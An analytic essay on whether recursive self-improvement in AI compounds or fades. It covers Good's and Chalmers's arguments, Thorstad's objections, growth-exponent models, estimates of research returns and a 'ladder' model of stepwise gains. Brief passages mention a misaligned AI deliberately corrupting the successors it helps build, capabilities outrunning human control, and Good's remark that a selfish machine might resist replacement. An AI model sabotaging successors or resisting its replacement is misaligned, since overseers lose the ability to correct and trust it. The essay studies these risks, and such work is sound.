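# Ladder and Domino Models of Recursive Self-Improvement: Whether Small Gains Can Chain into Large Ones

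## Recursive self-improvement and the question of what one gain leads to

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help make the next ones. It includes cases where people still do most of the work. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, describes it as "when AI systems help train their successors". Parts of the process already exist. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, lists some minor examples: researchers have used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and AI now helps write the code of new AI systems.

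AI can help with AI research, but it is harder to say what that help leads to. A better system might produce another gain of the same size, a smaller one, or several at once, and over many rounds these possibilities would have very different outcomes.

### Good's argument and the step it leaves open

The best-known version of the idea comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. He published it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The argument has four steps:

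1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Step 3 has more behind it than its brevity suggests. People built the first such machine, and the machine is a better designer than people are, so with the same resources it should be able to improve on their work, which is to say on itself. The same reasoning then applies to the machine it designs. (One could object that Good compared the machine with any single person, whereas large teams design machines. The first one might need many copies of itself before it outdoes the whole field that made it.)

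The argument doesn't specify how large each improvement is. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, repetition is only implicit in Good's paragraph, and even if we grant it, "better" may mean only very slightly better. If each machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, then after 50 rounds the latest machine is about 117 times as good as the first. If each gain is instead half the previous one (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), every machine still designs a better one, without end, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. Steps 1 to 3 are true in both cases, but step 4 is true only in the first.

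Gains from self-improvement can easily shrink with each pass. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster. When run on its own source code, it might speed itself up by 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and not at all after a few more. These numbers are illustrative, but the reason for the stall is fairly general: the rewriting makes the program faster without giving it any new ways to optimize code.

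Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the main proponents of the explosion thesis, uses the term "returns on cognitive reinvestment" in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) for how much additional thinking power a system gets when it spends its thinking on better hardware or algorithms for itself. The philosopher David Chalmers had earlier taken as a premise that more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the systems one can design. According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky thinks the process should either level off or explode, because only a very particular law of diminishing returns would produce anything in between. The economist Robin Hanson instead expects a mostly slow accumulation of improvements with no sharp change.

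Good had made the argument before 1965, with varying confidence. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he wrote that the explosion "will clearly occur" once a good enough machine can work on a better one. He was more careful in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), where he considered that there might be a ceiling: machines might become extremely useful for finding information and translating languages, while most of their work remained uninspired by the standards of gifted people. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. The paper's nearest thing to a supporting argument is about cost. If engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more. They could then teach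 this machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

In the notes to the 1962 paper, Good also defines "explosive" modestly, as far faster than has ever occurred before in any science. A burst of progress that later levelled off would meet this definition, so an explosion in his sense is compatible with a ceiling somewhere above human ability.

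John von Neumann had come close to the idea even earlier. In 1949 lectures quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), he proposed a critical size for automata. Automata below that size can build only machines simpler than themselves, but those above it can build more complex and capable ones, and the process can become explosive. Good's argument starts from a machine already past any such point, while von Neumann's version would require finding where that point is.

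### Who improves what

"Self-improvement" covers several arrangements. The most literal is a system that edits itself, rewriting its own code. A system can also design and train a separate successor. Good saw a practical difference between these: a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better one, and he suggested getting round the difficulty by permitting the machine to improve itself, for example by becoming larger. (Yampolskiy wouldn't count mere enlargement as recursive. A system that buys more memory runs better, but to become better at improving itself it would have to engineer a faster kind of memory.)

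AI can also speed up human researchers who still do much of the work themselves. Yampolskiy calls this indirect recursive self-improvement and reserves "direct" for systems that make all the modifications. The indirect loop runs through people, who do not get faster when their tools do. *Sustained Strong Recursion*, an essay from 2008, illustrates this with a thought experiment. Chip engineers already used computers to design better computers, so one could say that Moore's law, the regular improvement of chips, was already recursive. The thought experiment asks how much later the next generation of chips would arrive if Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998. It then asks how much sooner the chips would arrive if the engineers had computers from 2018, in sealed boxes so that they could use the speed but learn nothing from the design. If the answer to both is "not much", the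 loop exists but is weak.

Definitions differ on whether a weak loop counts as recursive self-improvement. For Yampolskiy, a truly recursive system gets better at getting better and, in theory, escapes diminishing returns. LessWrong similarly distinguishes a linear succession of improvements from improvement in the ability to improve. Building this into the definition excludes any process whose gains fade, which settles by definition a question that needs evidence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses a broader definition that includes cases where gains quickly fizzle out, which rightly leaves that question to evidence.

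### Three loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three loops through which AI can feed back into its own development: a software loop, a chip technology loop and a chip production loop.

In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data and the techniques that developers apply to a model after its main training. This produces a better AI, which then improves the software again. The main delay is training a new leading model, which Forethought estimates takes about three months, though adjustments after training take much less time. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of firms such as NVIDIA and TSMC. Better designs let the same factories produce more computing power, but the factories need many months to adopt the new technology and then produce a stock of chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build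 more chips and eventually more factories, each of which takes years to build.

Forethought expects software research to be automated first, then chip research, then chip production. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies own the workflows they would automate. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on knowledge that individual specialists pass on to apprentices. Chip production also needs advanced robotics.

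The loops add to one another, so progress could still accelerate even if the software loop is too weak to sustain it alone. Forethought estimates, very roughly, a 50% chance that software alone could sustain accelerating progress once AI does all the research. The estimate rises to about 75% for software and chip technology together and about 90% for all three loops. These figures leave out human obstacles such as regulation or conflict. If they are roughly right, the disagreement about runaway growth is mostly about software, the fastest loop, which would leave people the least time to respond.

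### Three pictures of what follows a gain

Suppose an AI system finds a way to make training runs 10% cheaper. The same budget now buys about 11% more runs. Suppose also that the developer uses them to produce a model with 5% more ability, meaning skill at AI research.

Under *proportional progress*, a percentage gain in ability raises the rate at which ability improves by the same percentage. A new model with 5% more ability than the old one adds ability 5% faster, but it also starts from a base that is 5% higher, so the percentage gain per month stays the same. Ability compounds like savings at a fixed rate of interest.

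The *ladder model* treats improvements as ordered steps, each requiring a certain level of ability. For example, a new model might be a few percent better than the old one, and the next step might be a better learning algorithm. If finding that algorithm takes a system 3% better than the old one, the new model can find it and improvement continues. If it takes a system 20% better, improvement stops until human researchers or additional hardware make up the difference. The new model's gain is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on how far apart the steps are.

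In the *domino model*, one improvement sets off others, so the total depends more on how the improvements connect than on the size of the first. Cheaper runs might make an experiment affordable for the first time. The experiment might expose a fault in the training data, and fixing it might produce a model that writes better test code, which speeds up two other projects. If something other than the cost of runs is holding up a laboratory's work, the same saving might set off nothing at all. The quantity to estimate is the average number of further improvements each improvement causes, which is analogous to the average number of new neutrons each neutron in a nuclear reactor gives rise to.

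"Ladder" and "domino" have no standard technical meaning. The closest existing terms are Yudkowsky's "cascade" and "cycle". As Yampolskiy reports them, a cascade is one development leading to another, and a cycle is a repeatable cascade that benefits the optimisation it started from.

### What turns on the answer

In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that assesses risk from frontier AI development, two researchers give a reason for studying recursive self-improvement. Judging the risk from future systems requires forecasting how capable they will be. Capabilities have grown rapidly for five years, and it would help to know whether to expect that growth to accelerate.

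Acceleration would cut the warning time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that recursive self-improvement would probably speed up capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside the companies, and society's ability to understand and respond. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe this as a widening gap between what AI systems can do and the capacity of people and institutions to control them. They caution that a widening gap doesn't by itself show that control is inadequate, since existing safeguards may have margin to spare, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe.

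Faster improvement would also widen one developer's lead over the others. If a rival is three months behind and ability doubles every year, the leader's system is about 19% more able than the rival's. If ability doubles every month, the leader's system is eight times as able. Forethought expects an intelligence explosion in software alone to concentrate power among whoever owns the AI chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States. It expects an explosion that needs chip factories and robots to spread power across a broader industrial base and more countries.

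Larger jumps in capability would also deprive people of the chance to learn from the failures of intermediate systems. When capabilities rise a little with each release, people can see what goes wrong with a moderately powerful system before anyone builds a very powerful one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes another danger, which comes from recursive self-improvement itself, whatever its speed. A single AI with the wrong goals, put to work on its successors, could deliberately corrupt all of them.

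A process that fades can still cause an upheaval, though. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, a rapid software explosion slows down after increasing the effective computing power behind AI about a thousandfold.

Some arguments for catastrophe don't require an intelligence explosion. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that they think it "decently likely" that an AI will improve itself to superintelligence with unprecedented speed. But they say their case requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass us, and that it matters little how fast this happens. They see the possibility of fast improvement as a reason to act soon, because there may be very little time left once AI is slightly better than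 people at everything. Evidence that gains fade would therefore weaken their case for urgency but not most of the rest of their argument, and evidence that gains chain together wouldn't prove the rest, since we can't infer what a system will do from how fast it improves.

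## Proportional progress and diminishing returns

Good's argument needs a premise about how much better each machine is than the one that designed it. Chalmers (2010) supplied one in *The Singularity*, the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is true, the gains don't shrink from one machine to the next.

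### The thesis as an induction step

Chalmers argues by mathematical induction that AI more intelligent than any human will lead to superintelligence, which he defines as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Induction proves a claim for every whole number by proving it for the first and showing that each case implies the next. Chalmers calls the first superhuman system AI₁ and its creators, who may be people, AI₀. For example, AI₁ might be 10% more intelligent than AI₀.

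1. AI₀ was able to create AI₁.
2. AI₁ is 10% more intelligent than AI₀. By the proportionality thesis, the best system AI₁ can create is at least 10% better than the best system AI₀ could create.
3. The best system AI₀ could create was at least as good as AI₁. So AI₁ can create a system, AI₂, that is at least 10% more intelligent than AI₁.
4. AI₂ now stands to AI₁ as AI₁ stood to AI₀, so steps 2 and 3 apply again, and so on.

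If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, 49 generations of 10% are enough.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 2, which Chalmers calls its most crucial assumption. He lists three ways it could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, returns might diminish so that each gain is, say, half the previous one, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers.

He also points out that his argument does not require the full thesis. The thesis only has to hold for one kind of system that can keep producing more of its kind, and only for a limited number of generations, such as 100. The argument also works for capacities other than intelligence, as long as having more of the capacity brings a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it. Programming ability might be such a capacity, but whether abilities people care about more, such as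 scientific reasoning, would rise along with it is a separate question.

The thesis doesn't settle how fast any of this happens. Gains of 10% per generation mean exponential growth only if every generation takes the same time. Chalmers treats speed as a second argument. Suppose that designers double the speed of computers every two years of their own working time, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. (He accepts that physics would intervene.)

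The result also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the hundredfold gain above is a rise from 0 to 2. The thesis is therefore meaningful only relative to a scale on which "twice as much" has consequences. For recursive self-improvement, the natural choice is how fast a system does research.

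### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is thin. He observes that small differences in design ability among people seem to produce large differences in what they design: Turing designed a computer, and an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds two faults with this. The example comes from a single moment very early in computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it can't support a claim that returns stay high over 49 generations. It also conflates intelligence with design ability, since plenty of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Chalmers can avoid the second fault, though not the first, by running the argument on design ability alone. But then Turing's machines would need to have had some design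 ability of their own, and it isn't obvious that they had any.

Thorstad also gives five general reasons for doubt. The first is the size of the claim. He takes the claim to be that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which would need extraordinary evidence. Accelerating trends have also misled people before. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model published in 1960 projected an infinite population by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

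This is a good reason not to extend a curve indefinitely, but the low starting probability applies to the full claim, which includes improvement by many orders of magnitude. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use "intelligence explosion" for a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Such an acceleration would be alarming even if it then stopped, and predicting it requires less evidence than the claim Thorstad argues against.

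His second reason is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. From 1971 to 2014, Moore's law continued only because research effort rose enough to offset an eighteen-fold fall in the productivity of semiconductor research. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't help, because the easy ideas run out no matter who does the research.

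The best reply is that, even if all of this is true, the outcome depends on how fast the workforce grows. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, describes a toy laboratory with a fixed stock of chips. It starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the next doubling instead takes three papers and the one after that takes 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two each time the workforce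 doubles, and slows if it grows by more.

In Thorstad's own example of chips, research effort rose eighteen-fold, or about four doublings. If transistor counts doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, they doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort came with roughly five doublings of chip density. If the chips had themselves been the researchers, the workforce would easily have grown faster than the difficulty of the research. Because chips don't do research, falling research productivity was enough to make Moore's law expensive. AI software might be different, so the question depends on how much research productivity falls, not only on whether it falls.

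Third, Thorstad expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of the steps in a process can go faster and the rest can't, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. The arithmetic is right, but a tenfold speed-up would already be enormous. The cap also rises as the slow part shrinks, reaching a hundredfold if only 1% can't be sped up. Chan and colleagues point to a model in which automation overcomes its bottlenecks if it spreads fast enough through software and hardware research. They add that there are no good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would hold back the rest. Scarce computing power for experiments could also limit progress. This objection seems to me unresolved, because both sides lack the measurements.

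Thorstad's fourth reason is physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times the diameter of an atom, they generate heat that is hard to remove, and new factories cost billions of dollars. Any path to better AI must eventually meet similar limits. Chalmers accepts that limits exist but sees little reason to think human intelligence is close to them, since it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached them. Forethought adds that the first AI able to do all AI research will probably have used far more computation in training than a human brain uses in growing up, so there should be considerable room to make the software more efficient without new hardware. They disagree about how far away the limits are, and growth could accelerate for a long time if the limits are distant.

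Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the inputs that produce it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains in performance. The best circuits held 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, he says, we would have to believe that computers became 33 million times more intelligent over that period.

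Part of this comes from the choice of scale. On the Elo scale, used to rate chess players, a fixed number of extra points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by a fixed factor, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds. Thorstad invites defenders to name a metric that does rise exponentially, and the length of the tasks AI can complete is a reasonable candidate. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems could complete only seconds-long AI research tasks in 2023 and now complete tasks that take human experts hours to days. But computing power and research effort also grew very quickly over those years, so this doesn't show that AI could sustain the trend by itself.

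A model of the feedback loop can also leave out intelligence, as the toy laboratory does. Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, even if none of them is smarter. That is enough to drive the loop, but it doesn't show that the loop ends in superintelligence, since the result might just be a very large number of mediocre researchers.

### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom models the rate at which intelligence changes as optimization power (design effort, weighted by quality) divided by recalcitrance (the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence). If a system does its own design work, optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. Bostrom also considers a case in which recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence.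 With his illustrative figures, intelligence then grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

He supports the idea of falling recalcitrance by supposing that about constant effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, which he considers roughly in line with Moore's law plus software advances. Thorstad points out that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant. Once we account for the increase in effort, the historical record suggests that recalcitrance rose.

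Sebastian Benthall raised a different objection in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), arguing that an explosion would require a system to improve its predictions rapidly by modifying itself, but that self-modification alone can improve them only so much because it adds no new data. This argument is somewhat persuasive in biology, where data come from slow and costly experiments. It is less so in mathematics and coding, where models already learn by generating their own attempts and checking whether they succeed, as Chan and colleagues note.

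The ratio is hard to disagree with because it only identifies the two quantities that matter. To make a prediction from it, one must specify how each quantity changes as the system improves.

### The growth exponent

The standard model does this with a single number. Let A be ability at AI research, and suppose that

dA/dt = cA^p

where dA/dt is the rate at which ability rises and c is a constant. A 1% gain in ability raises this rate by about p percent. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, cA^(p−1), and there are three cases:

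- If p is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as ability rises. Ability keeps growing, but more slowly than any exponential. At p = 0 it rises by the same amount every month, and at p = 0.5 it eventually grows with the square of time.
- If p equals 1, the percentage growth rate stays constant and ability grows exponentially. This is proportional progress.
- If p is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises with ability. The solution reaches infinity at a finite date, which means in practice that the equation must stop holding before then.

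A process with p = 0.5 eventually passes every finite level. Gains that halve each time diminish much more severely, because their total stays below a ceiling. No fixed value of p produces this pattern, since p must keep falling as the system approaches the ceiling.

(The exponent p describes how fast ability grows. It isn't the multiplication factor, which counts how many further improvements one improvement causes.)

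### Where p comes from

The economist Charles Jones proposed a model of innovation in 1995 that separates the forces behind p. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. For now, let A be the efficiency of AI software and assume that ability at AI research rises in step with it. With L for the amount of research labour, Jones's equation is

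dA/dt = cL^λ A^(1−β)

The exponent λ describes how progress scales with the number of researchers working at once. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. λ is usually lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some problems are hard to divide. At λ = 0.5, twice as many researchers make only about 41% more progress.

The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 0, a fixed team makes the same percentage gain every year. If β = 0.5, the same team makes percentage gains half as fast once software is four times as efficient. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from web training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

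With a fixed number of human researchers, L is constant and the growth exponent is 1 − β, which is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues report that the exponent is below 1 in studies of agriculture, semiconductors and AI software. Software has still improved quickly because the number of researchers has kept growing.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. Replacing L with A in Jones's equation gives

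dA/dt = cA^λ A^(1−β) = cA^(1+λ−β)

so p = 1 + λ − β. The extra researchers add λ to the exponent and the increasing difficulty subtracts β. It follows that p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when the returns ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1.

If research effort doubles at regular intervals, software settles into steady growth in which efficiency doubles λ/β times for each doubling of cumulative effort. This number is r, so one can estimate r from the work of human researchers, before AI automates anything. In the toy laboratory, r is about 0.6 when each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, and about 1.7 when it takes one and a half times as many. For chips, Thorstad's example gives an estimate of five.

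Since p − 1 equals β(r − 1), p and r cross 1 together, but if β is small, p can be only slightly above 1 even when r is high. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* states the condition in terms of accumulated work. Once full automation is under way, each additional percent of cumulative research, not counting duplicated effort, raises the growth rate by r − 1 percent, or 0.2 percent at r = 1.2.

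### Just above and just below 1

Yudkowsky's view that self-improvement should either level off or explode treats p = 1 as a sharp threshold, which it is in the long run. But when p is close to 1, the growth curves for values just above and just below it take a long time to diverge.

Take p = 1.1 and p = 0.9. With β = 0.5, these correspond to r = 1.2 and r = 0.8. Each doubling of ability takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, which is about 93% as long in the first case and about 107% as long in the second. If the first doubling takes a year, the two processes go as follows:

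| | p = 0.9 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 12.9 months | 12 months | 11.2 months |
| Third doubling | 13.8 months | 12 months | 10.4 months |
| Sixth doubling | 17.0 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Time to grow 8-fold | 3.2 years | 3 years | 2.8 years |
| Time to grow 1,024-fold | 13.9 years | 10 years | 7.5 years |

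After three doublings, the explosive process is only about five months ahead of the fading one, and real measurements are far too imprecise to tell them apart. For language models, the research group Epoch estimates that training efficiency doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. With that much uncertainty, a 7% change from one doubling to the next would be undetectable.

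After ten doublings the difference is obvious, because the doubling time has halved in the process with p = 1.1 and doubled in the other. The first process would reach infinity about 15 years after it began, while the other would keep slowing down. So we couldn't tell from a few years of steady exponential progress under full automation whether p was above or below 1. If p were 2 or 0.3, we'd know much sooner.

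### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson estimated r by comparing how fast software had improved with how fast the research effort behind it had grown. Their main evidence is Epoch's analysis of image recognition, where algorithms doubled in efficiency about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Epoch used the number of researchers in the field as a stand-in for research effort. Its estimates for other areas, which Eth and Davidson consider less relevant to leading AI systems, vary widely:

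| Area | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (5th to 95th percentile: 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |

They add a cruder figure for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithms improved by about 28% a year on problems with large datasets, while American programming employment and the number of computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, which they advise taking "with an especially large grain of salt".

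Their remaining adjustments rely on judgement. Techniques that developers apply after a model's main training multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. Measures of efficiency don't fully capture new capabilities, and accounting for these might plausibly raise r by another factor of two. This brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. But all the data come from years when growing computing power allowed more experiments, so they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where hardware is held fixed.

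The final range for r has 1 well inside it and depends at least as much on the adjustments as on the data. I read it as evidence that r could easily be above 1, but not as evidence that it is.

The two ends of the range lead to quite different outcomes, but software can still improve a lot when r is low. Suppose full automation begins with software doubling once a month. At r = 0.7, ignoring duplicated effort, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, yet software still improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. At r = 3, which is above the adjusted range, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

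Eth and Davidson also co-wrote Chan and colleagues' September 2026 paper, which uses newer estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. These range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research, with substantial uncertainty. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about 1.5 years.

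The condition that r stays at these levels is demanding, because it has to hold over a very long stretch of improvement. In the standard model, the pace of progress is proportional to A^(p−1). If researchers never duplicate one another's work (λ = 1), a tenfold rise in pace requires software to become about 130 times as efficient at r = 1.9, a thousand times at r = 1.5, and a million times at r = 1.2. Duplication raises all three figures. Forethought expects r to fall eventually, reaching 0 at the physical limit, but no one knows where it would drop below 1.

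All of these estimates assume a future in which AI does the whole job. Cunningham and colleagues look at the present. They calculate that progress would accelerate by itself if each one-point gain on Epoch's Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many benchmarks, raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. A rough calculation from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers suggests that the increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, with signs that it has recently been rising.

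### Weak points in the estimates

The most obvious weakness is that the data cover few fields. Progress in image recognition from 2012 to 2022 was measured well, but it may not resemble progress in language models. Forethought mentions preliminary work at Epoch suggesting that r is at least as high for language models, but that is thin evidence for the case that matters most. A count of researchers is also a poor measure of effort. If newcomers to a booming field are less skilled on average than the people already there, effort has grown more slowly than the headcount and the true r is higher than estimated. The true r is lower than estimated if researchers have been getting better tools.

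Growing computing power creates a subtler bias. Every few years, a new scale of hardware may have brought its own easy discoveries, such as algorithms that only work on models of that size. On fixed hardware, researchers would be limited to the discoveries available at one scale, and β could be much higher than it appears from the historical record.

The data also measure efficiency, whereas the argument is about intelligence, or at least research ability. Most of the studies track how much computation it takes to train a system to a given level, but the toy laboratory example depends on how much it takes to run one. Forethought responds that developers can use more efficient training to build larger and more capable models, and usually prefer to. It also argues that new capabilities have done more than efficiency to make AI useful, in which case efficiency data understate progress.

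That may be right about the past, but the connection could weaken. Cunningham and colleagues point out that efficiency can accelerate while capabilities don't, if each gain in efficiency adds less capability than the last. They also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimizing the benchmarks of AI research, from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Even with an r above 1 for efficiency, then, software could become more efficient very quickly while its effects on the world grow much more slowly. This is Thorstad's last objection again, and I don't think the estimates of r refute it.

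The model also assumes that r is constant, so every doubling of cumulative effort brings the same number of doublings in software. Forethought defends this assumption partly by analogy with transistors and solar panels, whose costs fell for decades by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative output. A theoretical argument also supports the assumption. If a field contains many independent problems whose difficulty varies over orders of magnitude, returns to effort should be roughly logarithmic. Forethought still considers the assumption one of the likelier sources of a mistake that would overturn its analysis.

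Finally, the equation treats ability as a smooth curve, although new models arrive in separate rounds (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* corrects for this). Smoothness means that, in the equation, a system slightly better at research always makes progress slightly faster and never faces a discovery it is just too weak to make.

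## The ladder model: whether each gain brings the next within reach

The ladder model replaces the growth equation's smooth curve with separate steps, so a system can stop improving entirely where a slightly better one would continue.

### The step condition

Number the improvements in the order in which a system has to make them. Step n requires ability d(n) and adds a gain g(n). A system that starts with ability A₀ has collected all the earlier gains by the time it faces step n, so it can take the step if

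A₀ + g(1) + g(2) + … + g(n−1) ≥ d(n)

The climb ends at the first step where this is false. The table shows three systems that start with an ability of 10. Each cell gives the system's ability when it reaches the step, followed by the ability the step requires.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even steps, gains of 3 | 10 / 10 | 13 / 12 | 16 / 14 | 19 / 16 | | Takes all four, reaches 22 |
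| Even steps, gains of 1 | 10 / 10 | 11 / 12 | | | | Stops at 11 |
| Widening steps, gains of 3 | 10 / 10 | 13 / 12 | 16 / 15 | 19 / 19 | 22 / 24 | Stops at 22 |

With gains of 3, both systems rise in ability from 10 to 13, 16, 19 and 22, although one has evenly spaced steps and the other has widening ones. Someone who saw only those numbers couldn't tell which system was about to stop, because four successes don't show whether the fifth step is within reach.

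The margin (ability minus requirement) is more informative. It goes 0, 1, 2, 3 on the evenly spaced steps and 0, 1, 1, 0 on the widening ones. But nobody knows what a discovery requires until someone has made it. The number of failed attempts before each success is a rough substitute, since a shrinking margin should usually mean more failures.

Diminishing returns alone don't stop a climb, because the condition compares gains with the gaps between requirements. Suppose ability starts at 10, the gains are 3, 1.5, 0.75 and so on, and the gaps also halve, so that the requirements are 10, 12, 13, 13.5 and so on. Every step is within reach and the climb never ends, although ability never reaches 16. A climb can also stop while gains are growing, if the gaps grow faster. The condition leaves out time, so a climb can continue even if each step takes ten times as long as the last.

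The sharp cut-off is a simplification. A system slightly too weak for a step may still get there by luck: if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts will include at least one success about 63% of the time. When attempts take few resources and are easy to check, the capability a step requires therefore depends on how many attempts the system can make. If each attempt requires an expensive training run, the cut-off is much closer to a strict limit.

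### Help, other routes and dead ends

People or new hardware can help a system past a step it can't make itself, but how far this gets it depends on the requirements of the later steps. Consider the system that stopped at 11. If people make step 2 for it, it reaches 12 and needs 14. If they make step 3 as well, it reaches 13 and needs 16. The shortfall grows with each step, so people end up making nearly all of them. Now consider a system with requirements of 10, 12, 18, 20 and 22 and gains of 3. It also looks stuck when it stops at 16, but a single hardware upgrade that adds 2 to its ability puts all the remaining steps within reach.

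A system may also have more than one way to improve. The system that stopped at 22 could continue if a different improvement required only 21. A stall is therefore weaker evidence of a real limit if the system has tried few alternatives.

A dead end is a design that every small change makes worse, even though better designs exist. A system that accepts only immediate gains can't leave one, however many attempts it makes. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Hyperagents*. AI agents had to get a simulated four-legged robot to raise its torso as high as possible by writing its reward function, the score it learns from. Standing tall works fairly well and jumping works better, but small adjustments to a standing posture don't produce a jump. Agents from one self-improving system often stayed stuck on standing.

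Finally, a system can gain in a skill that doesn't help it take the next step. As Zhang and colleagues point out, an agent that gets better at writing poetry doesn't necessarily get better at editing its own code. Skills may not transfer well even within AI research. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared agents with and without experience from other AI research tasks.

On 19 target tasks, the experience helped five models more often than it hurt them, but the opposite was true for Gemini and LongCat.

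### Testing whether a better system is a better improver

Since 2023, researchers have built small self-improving loops out of coding agents. An agent here is a language model plus a scaffold, the surrounding code that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. Because the scaffold is code, an agent that can program can rewrite its own scaffold. In nearly all of these experiments, the model itself stays fixed.

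To test whether earlier gains in a self-improvement loop help produce later ones, researchers can run the loop twice, once with each improved agent doing the next round of editing and once with the original agent doing every round. A rising score in the first run isn't enough evidence by itself, because the original agent might have found the same improvements one after another.

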